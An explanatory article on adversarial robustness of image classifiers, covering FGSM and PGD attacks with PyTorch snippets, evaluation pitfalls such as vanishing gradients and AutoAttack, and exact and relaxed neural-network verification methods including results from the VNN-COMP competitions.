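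Scalac's company blog post *How can we make Machine Learning safer and more stable?* reports a separate version of the experiment with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). The robust classifiers again misclassified slightly more ordinary digits and kept fewer, stronger features. When an attack succeeded, the ordinary classifier gave its wrong answer with high confidence, while the robust ones' outputs were close to the decision boundary. Scalac attributes the simpler weights to robust training eliminating weights smaller than ε. This is not quite right, because whether a weight is eliminated depends on how ε compares with the evidence in the pixel, whatever the weight's current size.

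*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) makes a broader case for the ordinary penalty, weight decay, which usually penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm. Weight decay rescales the data relative to the loss, whereas adversarial training shifts it, in the linear formula by subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. In the paper's experiments, weight decay stayed stable over a wider range of settings, while adversarial training tended to make other vulnerabilities worse.

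The dual norms may explain how that can happen. Suppose one classifier spreads its weight evenly over 100 pixels, with 0.01 on each, and another puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel. Both have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so an ℓ∞ attacker can lower their margins equally, and robust training against ℓ∞ attacks doesn't favor the first. But an attacker with an ℓ1 limit, who can change a few pixels a lot, can lower the second classifier's margin 100 times as much. This supports the paper's warning about other kinds of attack, but it doesn't make weight decay a substitute when the ℓ∞ limit is the right one. The paper recommends combining the two methods, which gave a small model that resisted several kinds of attack.

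### When robust regression matches the lasso

In the University of Waterloo exercise, the attacker shifts whole columns of the data table, and the worst-case loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The tutorial's attacker instead changes each example separately, by at most ε in every feature. Whether the penalty is still a separate term in this case depends on the loss function.

If an example's prediction error is r, the attacker can increase its size from |r| to |r| + ε‖w‖₁. When the loss is the absolute error, averaging over the examples gives

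(average of |r|) + ε‖w‖₁,

which is exactly an ordinary ℓ1 penalty. The more common squared error instead gives

(average of r²) + 2ε‖w‖₁·(average of |r|) + ε²‖w‖₁².

The middle term resembles the lasso's penalty, but it weakens as the model's errors shrink, much as the penalty on the weights does in classification. Robust regression and the lasso are therefore closely related, but they coincide only for particular combinations of attacker and loss.

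Researchers use the lasso to pick out a few relevant variables from many, for example in predicting disease risk from genetic data. They usually choose λ by testing different values on held-out data (cross-validation). Cross-validation can be unreliable on small datasets, and it often keeps too many variables. In adversarial training, the corresponding setting is ε, which describes how far each measurement might be off, so a researcher may be able to choose it from what they know about the measurements instead.

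Speed has been an obstacle to adversarial training of linear models. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) point out that the problem is convex for these models, so training can converge much faster than with the methods developed for deep learning. General-purpose convex solvers can still be slow on large datasets, so the researchers designed specialized algorithms for regression and classification. They treat the tutorial's warm-up example as a statistical method worth using for its own sake.

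### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions, so that many small changes to the input add up. Earlier work had attributed the vulnerability to nonlinearity and overfitting. Linearity would also help explain why the same adversarial example often fools networks with different designs or training data. Two linear classifiers that have learned similar weights share most of sign(w), so one perturbation works on both.

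In the MIT lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They add that a classifier with many inputs usually has a large ℓ1 norm, which magnifies a small perturbation. However, having many pixels is not enough to cause the problem. Replacing each pixel with four copies, each with a quarter of the original weight, quadruples the number of pixels but doesn't change the score, the ℓ1 norm or the perturbation size needed for a successful attack. Extra pixels make a classifier more vulnerable only if it uses them to add up weak evidence that an attacker can reverse.

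Some of the error in the MNIST experiment also comes from using a linear classifier. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If the classifier first set every pixel above 0.5 to 1 and every other pixel to 0, a change of at most 0.2 could not alter the result for any pixel that started below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the attack would lose most of its effect. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a simple model of data with two-valued features, in which a linear classifier needs far more training data to be robust than to be accurate. Adding a threshold of this kind removes the gap. The 85% error rate therefore describes linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way, and is weak evidence of how hard it is to tell zeros from ones robustly.

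The first step of the derivation still works for a deep network with two classes. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the attacker wants the smallest margin. The next step fails because the network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, so the attacker can't choose each δᵢ separately.

*Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* extends the exact approach to several losses and norms, covering regression, classification, matrix completion and two-layer neural networks. Some of the solutions are formulas, and others come from convex problems that a computer can solve reliably. They don't cover the deeper networks in the rest of the tutorial.

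With a deep network, robust training also loses its guarantee of reaching the best model, because the loss is not convex in the parameters. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the robust loss with respect to w equals the gradient of the ordinary loss on the altered image x − y·ε·sign(w), so training on the formula for the robust loss takes exactly the same steps as training on worst-case images. A deep network can only be trained on the images, and this works only as well as the attack that generates them.

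The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the linear solution to a network, taking the signs from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It would be exact if the network were linear throughout the ball. Mądry and colleagues strongly discourage relying on it for attack or defence, because the gradient at the original image is often a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the ball.

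## Attacking small digit networks with gradient steps

The exact formula for a linear classifier's worst case doesn't work for a ReLU network, which is linear only within separate regions of its input space. When a perturbation switches a unit on or off, the slope of the loss changes for every pixel that feeds that unit. So the best change to one pixel depends on the changes to the others, and no simple formula gives the most damaging combination.

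A set of Korean notes on the tutorial's third chapter, *Moving to neural networks*, includes code that builds a network with one input, three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and one output. The code trains the network for 100 steps on random numbers and plots its output for inputs between −3 and 3, for comparison with a linear function. The network's curve is much more irregular, so a small change to the input can raise the loss enormously, and the change that raises it most is hard to find.

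An attacker can still try perturbations and measure the loss. If some permitted δ raises the loss to 2.3, the largest possible loss is at least 2.3, however the attacker found δ. Every permitted perturbation gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a better attack finds a higher one. If an attack fools a network on 7,000 of 10,000 test images, at least 7,000 are vulnerable, but the attack may have missed a way to fool it on the other 3,000. Ruling that out requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss for those images.

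### Three networks and one large step

Kolter and Mądry test their attacks on three MNIST classifiers. The two-layer network has one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units between the 784 input pixels and the ten class scores. The four-layer network has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 units. The third network is convolutional. Its first four layers slide 3-by-3-pixel filters across the image to detect the same patterns at every position, and its last two are fully connected. The networks have about 159,000, 188,000 and 380,000 parameters, respectively, which is tiny by modern standards.

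Zhang retrained the three networks in 2020 and got clean errors (the share of unaltered test images misclassified) of 2.85%, 2.10% and 1.05%. Kolter and Mądry's convolutional network in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* had a clean error of 1.06% at the end of training.

The first attack is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, computed at the unaltered image. For a small enough δ,

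ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ≈ ℓ(h(x), y) + gᵀδ.

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the solution for linear classifiers applies again. The attacker sets

δ = ε · sign(g),

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁. Gu (2022), in *L3.2 Adversarial Attacks*, gets the same formula another way. Start at δ = 0, take an enormous step along the gradient, and clip every pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. Any pixel with a non-zero gradient ends up at one of the two limits, so only the signs matter.

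FGSM needs only one gradient, but it relies on the slope at the starting point holding all the way to the edge of the ball. Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel as follows, with straight lines between the points.

| Change to the pixel | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The loss slopes upwards to the right at zero, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to 0.1. The loss there is 0.6, lower than before the attack.

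FGSM still does a lot of damage on real digits. Haim (2021), in *Introduction To Adversarial Examples*, a lecture at the Weizmann Institute, reports that it cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST classifier from 98.7% to 40.7%, an attack error of 59.3%. Another of his slides, which credits the tutorial and gives ε = 0.1, labels 98.7% and 40.0% as errors. The first can only be an accuracy, since a 98.7% error on ordinary digits would be far worse than guessing, and the second is also listed as an accuracy in the table.

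### Small steps and tiny gradients

PGD, in its plain form, recomputes the gradient after each step:

δ := clip(δ + α · g, −ε, ε),

where α is the step size and the clipping returns δ to the ball. In the one-pixel example, suitably small steps would climb to 0.03, where the loss is 1.3, and stay there.

When Kolter and Mądry run this attack on the convolutional network with ε = 0.1, they use a step size of 10,000 because the gradient at the original image is tiny. As in the pig attack, the loss is almost flat when the network is very confident, as trained digit networks often are. If a pixel's gradient is 0.000001, then 1,000 steps with α = 0.01 move it by only 0.00001, while a single step with α = 10,000 moves it by 0.01. The code averages the loss over a batch of images, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size, but the attack multiplies the gradient by the batch size to undo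 this, so the averaging isn't why the step size is so large.

Even with that step size and 1,000 steps, Zhang found the attack not much more effective than FGSM, and one picture of a 0 seemed unchanged. No single step size suits every image. Once the network becomes less confident in its answer, the gradient can grow by a factor of many thousands, and each step then pushes most pixels to one limit or the other, much as FGSM does. But a pixel whose gradient stays at 10⁻¹⁰ moves by only 0.001 over the whole attack.

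The remedy is to fix the length of the step and take only its direction from the gradient. This method is called normalised steepest descent, although the attacker is climbing. Each step adds the vector v that solves

maximise over v: vᵀg, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ α.

For the ℓ∞ norm this is FGSM's problem again with α in place of ε, so v = α · sign(g), and the update becomes

δ := clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε).

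For example, if two pixels have δ = (0.09, −0.04) and gradient signs (+, −), with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the step gives (0.11, −0.06) and clipping gives (0.10, −0.06). Only the sign of the gradient now matters, so a pixel with a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves as far as one with a gradient of 1. Most people now mean this version when they say PGD, and FGSM is the special case of one step from zero with α = ε.

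In PyTorch the whole attack fits in a short loop:

```python
delta = torch.zeros_like(x, requires_grad=True)
for _ in range(steps):
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, delta)
    delta = (delta + alpha * g.sign()).clamp(-eps, eps)
    delta = delta.detach().requires_grad_()
```

The last line makes PyTorch treat the new δ as a starting point, so it doesn't compute gradients back through earlier steps.

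Gu suggests making α a small fraction of ε and the number of steps a small multiple of ε/α. Kolter and Mądry's default settings fit this advice. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, a pixel's perturbation takes ten steps to go from zero to its limit, and they allow 20, which leaves time for some perturbations to reverse direction.

With those settings, *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports an attack error of 70.83% for the ordinary convolutional network. Between the first and tenth passes over the data, the clean error fell from 3.10% to 1.06%, but the attack error dipped and then rose, ending about four points higher than it started.

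The best evidence for taking several steps comes from attacking the same model with FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes several. Haim's classifier was 40.7% accurate under FGSM but only 7.3% accurate under PGD, so FGSM alone would have made about a third of the test images look safe when they were not. His PGD error of 92.7% is well above the 70.83% in the notes, perhaps because he used a different network or a longer attack.

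### Random restarts

Even with small steps, PGD can stop at a peak in the loss that isn't the highest one. In the one-pixel example, PGD starting from zero stops at a loss of 1.3 and misses the peak of 2.4 at the other end of the range. It would reach the higher peak from any starting point below −0.02, which covers 40% of the permitted range. An attacker who tries ten random starting points therefore has a 99.4% chance of finding the higher peak at least once.

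Kolter and Mądry's code draws each pixel's starting change uniformly at random between −ε and ε. After several runs, the attacker keeps the perturbation with the highest loss for each image, and an image counts as vulnerable if any run succeeded on it. Averaging the runs' error rates would lose the benefit of restarting. A reader notes in the Chinese blog post on the tutorial that restarts reduce the problem of local peaks but cannot remove it. With 784 pixels, the starting points that lead to the highest peak may fill far less than 40% of the ball.

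### Choosing the wrong answer, and measuring in ℓ2

For a targeted attack on the digits, Kolter and Mądry first maximise the target's score minus the true class's score, as they did with the pig. This can raise the target's score above the true class's while a third class scores higher than both. Suppose the network gives a picture of a 7 the scores 8 for "7", 5 for "9" and 1 for "0", and the attacker wants "0". If the attack changes these scores to 2, 6 and 4, "0" scores higher than "7", but the network predicts "9".

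Their second objective subtracts the scores of all the other classes from the target's score. As reproduced in the blog post, the code computes this as twice the target's score minus the sum of all ten scores. Lowering the score for "9" now increases the objective too. But so does lowering an irrelevant class from −5 to −20, which adds 15 points without changing the answer. A more direct choice would be the target's score minus the highest of the others, which is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

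All three objectives also benefit from using scores instead of probabilities, since the slope of a difference between scores doesn't shrink just because the network is confident.

Steepest descent also works with an ℓ2 limit. The best step of length α then points along the gradient, so v = α · g/‖g‖₂. If the new δ is longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Suppose δ again starts at (0.09, −0.04) and the gradient is proportional to (3, −4). With α = 0.02, the step is (0.012, −0.016), which gives (0.102, −0.056). This vector has length 0.116, and shrinking it to 0.1 gives about (0.088, −0.048). Pixels with larger gradients change more, so ℓ2 attacks tend to concentrate on parts of the image, while ℓ∞ attacks spread out. ℓ2 limits also have to be larger than ℓ∞ limits. A comparable MNIST exercise, SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Neural Networks on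 MNIST dataset*, allows an ℓ2 change of 3.0.

### Pixels darker than black

As in the linear example, Kolter and Mądry's FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD functions keep δ between −ε and ε but never check that x + δ is a valid image. With ε = 0.1, the attack can set a black pixel to −0.1 or a white one to 1.1, values that no image file in this format can store. SecML sets limits of 0 and 1 in its own exercise. In the loop above, one extra line after the clipping would be enough:

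```python
delta = (x + delta).clamp(0, 1) - x
```

The omission makes the networks look less robust than they are because it gives the attacker a larger set of images to choose from. The true maximum loss over a larger set is always at least as high. The same is very likely true of the loss PGD finds, although PGD could by luck do better with the tighter limits.

The effect of not clipping could be considerable on MNIST, because most of the pixels are exactly black. Half of each black pixel's permitted range, from −0.1 to 0, is invalid, so an attacker restricted to valid images can't darken those pixels. The 70.83% is therefore probably too high for such an attacker, and it isn't directly comparable with results from papers that enforce the pixel range. Comparisons within the notes are safer, because the code that computes upper bounds in the fourth chapter uses the same unclipped range,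 so the attacks and the proofs cover the same set of perturbations.

### How far to trust PGD

In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, Kolter and Mądry call PGD and its variants the strongest known attack. They had some evidence for this in 2018, since the random starts that Mądry's group tried had led to local maxima with similar loss. Exact verification of a small MNIST network also showed that Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack found perturbations within 12% of the smallest size that causes a misclassification.

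According to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, two investigations in 2018 found that only defences based on adversarial training, such as PGD training, still gave a significant improvement. Many other defences had hidden or distorted the gradients that attackers follow, without making the network more robust.

The small gradients in the digit experiment show how easily an attack can fail by accident. Multiplying all of an ordinary network's scores by 100 leaves its predictions and adversarial examples unchanged, because the highest score stays the highest. But if the true class led by 5 points, it now leads by 500, and the probability of a wrong answer is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD on the cross-entropy loss never moves. Random restarts help little, because almost every run ends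 at the same loss of zero. Agreement between runs, which Mądry's group took as a good sign, can therefore mean that they all failed in the same way.

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks designed partly to avoid this problem. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100. The third attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth tries random square patches and keeps those that raise the loss, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points.

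Models trained against PGD usually lost much less accuracy. Haim cites a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's lab that kept 53.29% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists the same network at 49.25%. PGD had overstated its robustness by about four points, which is enough to change a ranking, but the defence still worked. So the claim in the notes holds fairly well for PGD as a family of methods. It fails for the notebook's version, which uses a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, if that is the only test of an unfamiliar defence.

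A defender can design around any fixed set of attacks, including AutoAttack. Mądry and Kolter ended their tutorial by saying there was a major need for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester builds an attack for the particular defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry broke 13 published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive tests. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Their tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

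An adequate evaluation of an image classifier against norm-limited perturbations in 2025 or 2026 needs AutoAttack or something equally varied, and a serious attempt to break that specific defence. The tester should also check that the attack works. On MNIST, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, after which no classifier can beat a constant guess. The best constant guess is "1", which is right on 11.35% of the test set. If a network scores higher than that under such an attack, the attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

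## Proving how bad an attack can be, by exact search and relaxed bounds

When every attack tried on an image fails, either no permitted perturbation can fool the network or the attacks were too weak. The second half of the tutorial's third chapter offers two ways to find out which. One solves the inner maximisation exactly, and the other computes an upper bound on its value.

A tiny network is enough to compare the methods. Its only input is a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, it has two ReLU units, and its margin (the true class's score minus the wrong class's score) is

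m(δ) = 1.5 − relu(δ) − relu(−δ).

At most one of the two units is on at a time, so m(δ) equals 1.5 − |δ|. The smallest margin is 0.5, at δ = ±1, and because it is positive, no attack can succeed.

A gradient attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there, at a margin of 1.5, because PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 when its input is exactly 0, which makes the gradient zero. From any other starting point, the attack follows the slope outwards to δ = 1 or −1, where the margin is 0.5. But the attacker still can't tell whether some other δ would give a lower margin.

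### One switch for each undecided unit

Apart from its ReLUs, a network of this kind is entirely linear. Gu's slides, which follow the tutorial's notes, write the whole network as a list of constraints and look for the smallest possible value of

(score of the true class) − (score of the target class)

over all inputs within ε of the image. The weighted sums in each layer are ordinary linear equations, and the ℓ∞ limit is a pair of inequalities for each pixel. Only the ReLUs need special treatment.

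Let z be the weighted sum that enters a unit and r = max(0, z) its output. Suppose that z stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every permitted perturbation. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and r = z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and r = 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and the program gets an extra variable a that must be either 0 or 1, with four constraints:

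r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u·a,  r ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last constraint becomes r ≤ z. Together with r ≥ z, it forces r = z, and z can't be negative because r can't. The third constraint becomes r ≤ u, which always holds. When a = 0, the third constraint becomes r ≤ 0, so r = 0 and z can't be positive. The last constraint becomes r ≤ z − l, which holds because z is never below l. So a switches the unit on or off, and the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly.

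A mixed-integer linear program is a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can take it directly. In the tiny network, both units are undecided, with l = −1 and u = 1, so there are four settings of the switches. With the first unit on and the second off, δ is at least 0 and the margin falls to 0.5 at δ = 1. The reverse setting gives 0.5 at δ = −1. The units can be both on or both off only at δ = 0, where the margin is 1.5. The exact answer is the smallest of the four values, 0.5.

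A positive minimum proves that no permitted perturbation can raise the target class above the true class. As with a linear classifier, ten digits require nine such checks, one for each wrong answer. If all nine minima are positive, the image is provably safe at that ε. If any is negative, the solution contains a δ that fools the network, possibly one that every attack had missed. Repeating the checks in a binary search over ε finds the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

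The switches make exact search slow. With n undecided units there are 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so 30 units give about a billion. Solvers can rule out most patterns in large groups, but this isn't guaranteed. Kolter's former student Wong (2022) points out in the lecture notes *Verification* that checking such properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A fast method that always worked would also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known fast solution. Gu puts the practical limit for off-the-shelf solvers at around 100 hidden units, though he says it depends heavily on the problem, including the size of ε. A larger ε widens the range of every z, which leaves more units undecided.

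### The exact error rate of a digit classifier

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) took this approach much further in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They checked a small convolutional network, trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method, on all 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1. For 4.38% of the images, they found an adversarial example or the network was already wrong, and for the rest they proved that no adversarial example exists. Nobody had determined the exact adversarial error rate of an MNIST classifier before. The whole test set took about 10 hours on eight processors.

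The table gives their results for the networks on which they settled every image. Each row is a separately trained network.

| Training | ε | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
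| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |

The results support Kolter and Mądry's confidence in PGD at ε = 0.1, the limit they use. PGD missed only 27 vulnerable images on the first network at that limit, but 976 at ε = 0.4. Misses were most common where the smallest successful perturbation was close to ε, so that only a small part of the ball contained successful perturbations. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the notes, because Tjeng and colleagues allowed only valid pixel values.

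The certified network in the first row has 4,804 ReLU units, far more than Gu's 100, but most of them needed no switch. When the researchers computed l and u for the small ball around each image, only 121 units on average remained undecided. A network with the same architecture trained with PGD had 546 undecided units, and its mean time per image was 136 seconds, up from 3.5 for the certified network. The solver hit its 20-minute limit on about 3% of the images, so the PGD network's true error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

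Tjeng and colleagues sped up the search in two more ways. If a wrong digit's highest possible score is below another digit's lowest, it can never be the network's answer, so the solver can ignore it. In the first network, this removed between six and seven of the nine wrong answers for a typical image. They also computed the limits in stages, starting with a fast, crude method and using a slower one only for units that were still undecided. These limits covered only images inside the ball. When they instead computed the limits as if the attacker could submit any image, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 58.

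Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A network with only 500 units, trained by another certified method, took 312 seconds per image on average. About 298 of its units were undecided, and the solver could rule out none of the wrong digits in advance. It could only narrow the exact error to between 14.36% and 30.81%.

### Letting a switch be half on

The program becomes much easier if each a may take any value between 0 and 1. A unit can then be partly on, which no real ReLU can be, but the problem is now an ordinary linear program and needs no search over patterns. Eliminating a from the four constraints leaves

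r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of r against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along two of its sides. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so tighter limits help here too, and halving both cuts the area to a quarter. Kolter and Wong's convex region from 2017 uses the same triangle.

The relaxed minimum can be lower than the true one but never higher. So, as with that region, a positive value is still a proof, but a negative one is inconclusive.

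In the tiny network, the upper side of the triangle gives relu(δ) ≤ (1 + δ)/2 and relu(−δ) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every δ, so the margin is at least 0.5. This bound is exact, even though the relaxation may reach it with unit outputs that the real network can't produce. At δ = 0, for instance, the relaxation allows both units to output 0.5, for a margin of 0.5, while the real margin is 1.5.

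It is easy to find a network where the triangle does worse. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(δ₁, δ₂) = 2.5 − relu(δ₁ + δ₂) − relu(δ₁ − δ₂).

The true minimum is again 0.5, for example at δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0. Each weighted sum now ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles allow outputs of up to 1 + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 and 1 + (δ₁ − δ₂)/2. Their sum, 2 + δ₁, can be as large as 3. The relaxed minimum is therefore −0.5, so we can't use this relaxation to prove that the network is safe, even though it is.

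One remedy is to bring back some of the switches. If we fix the unit with input δ₁ + δ₂ as off and relax the other, the minimum is 0.5, so that case is safe. If we fix it as on, the relaxed minimum is still −0.5, so we also split on the other unit, and both resulting cases give 0.5. These three cases cover every possibility and prove the network safe, where a full search would have needed four. Mixed-integer solvers also use this method, called branch and bound, to avoid trying every pattern. In a larger network, a single relaxed bound can rule out millions of patterns.

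The other remedy is to use more information about each unit. The triangle uses only the range of the weighted sum, not the ranges of its individual inputs. Since δ₁ is at most 1, relu(δ₁ + δ₂) can't exceed 1 + δ₂, and relu(δ₁ − δ₂) can't exceed 1 − δ₂. The sum of the outputs is therefore at most 2, which proves the margin of 0.5 without splitting. Tjeng and colleagues mention that such constraints exist, and *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) works out the tightest ones for individual ReLU units and applies them to MNIST classifiers.

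### Passing intervals through the layers

All of these methods need limits l and u for every unit. The quickest way to get them is to carry an interval for each unit through the network, one layer at a time. A weighted sum is as small as possible when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. For the largest value, the roles are reversed. If W holds the layer's weights and b its constants, the new limits are

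lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,
upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and replaces the others with 0, and W⁻ does the same for the negative weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. In PyTorch, a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU takes a few lines:

```python
W_pos, W_neg = W.clamp(min=0), W.clamp(max=0)
lower = W_pos @ l + W_neg @ u + b
upper = W_pos @ u + W_neg @ l + b
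l, u = lower.clamp(min=0), upper.clamp(min=0)
```

In Gu's example, one input lies between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.1 and 0.4. Their sum lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so a unit that receives it is always on. The first input minus the second lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so a unit that receives the difference could be on or off and would need a switch.

Carrying the intervals through to the last layer gives a lower limit on the margin without a solver. The code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, which Kolter and Mądry copied almost entirely from the third chapter, subtracts the target's weights from the true class's and then bounds the resulting weighted sum. Bounding the two scores separately would give a looser limit. Suppose a unit's output r lies between 0 and 1, the true class's score is 2r and the target's is r. Separate bounds give a lower limit of 0 − 1 = −1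 on the margin, while bounding the difference, 2r − r = r, gives a lower limit of 0.

The remaining looseness comes from earlier layers. In the tiny network, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so intervals allow a margin as low as 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The first unit reaches 1 only when δ = 1 and the second only when δ = −1, so they can't both equal 1 at once, but the interval bound doesn't account for this. The results for the tiny network are as follows.

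| Method | Value | What it tells us about the true minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack from δ = 0 | 1.5 | at most 1.5 |
| Gradient attack from a random start | 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| Exact search over the switches | 0.5 | exactly 0.5, so the network is safe |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.5 | at least 0.5, so the network is safe |
| Intervals | −0.5 | at least −0.5, which proves nothing |

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose each layer replaces two inputs with their sum and their difference, plus constants large enough to keep every unit on. Two such layers double each input, apart from a constant. If both inputs can vary by 0.1 either way, the outputs of the second layer can vary by 0.2, but the interval bounds give 0.2 after one layer and 0.4 after two. After ten layers they are 32 times too wide. Kolter and Mądry make the same point in the fourth chapter, where they recall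 that the interval bounds were "not so bad" on the three-layer network from the third.

More careful relaxations also give loose bounds on networks that weren't trained for verification. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of them with the exact answer on small MNIST networks, and the best guaranteed ℓ∞ limit was less than half the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. A relaxation might therefore prove a network safe only up to ε = 0.05 when it is actually safe up to 0.1. Training on such bounds can narrow the gap considerably, as the tutorial's fourth chapter discusses.

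### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, including image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance and power systems. For each problem, a tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

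| Tool | Place | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of the problems. Its team, led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, had already won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

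α,β-CROWN combines the ideas in the tutorial with a faster way of computing bounds. Intervals carry two numbers per unit, but α,β-CROWN carries straight-line limits that still depend on the input. In the tiny network, the lines above the two units are (1 + δ)/2 and (1 − δ)/2. Adding them cancels δ and proves the margin of 0.5 with no linear-programming solver. The line below an undecided ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound. If the bound is still negative, the tool splits undecided units into on and off cases and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer program.

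SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with straight-line bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The competition counts it as taking part in only 17 of the 24 benchmarks, so the lack of splitting doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, a plain gradient attack came close to the best tool at finding counterexamples, while proving safety took much more elaborate methods.

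The number of undecided units still largely determines how long verification takes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a benchmark that makes old problems harder by rewriting a network so that settled units become undecided, without changing its output. For example, a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 is always on and outputs z, which equals 2 + relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z). Replacing it with the two relu units in this formula gives the same output, but both new units are undecided.

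Kaulen's own benchmark contains image classifiers trained with recent certified training methods to be as provably robust as possible. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 runs timed out. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and a wider version had 60.28%. But the wider network had more timeouts, 14.33% against 6.58%. If the certified figures count timeouts as failures, as is usual, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

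The networks in the competition vary widely in size. Ladner and colleagues list one image classifier with 138 million parameters. The two networks in the ViT benchmark have fewer than 80,000 each, about half as many as the tutorial's two-layer digit network.

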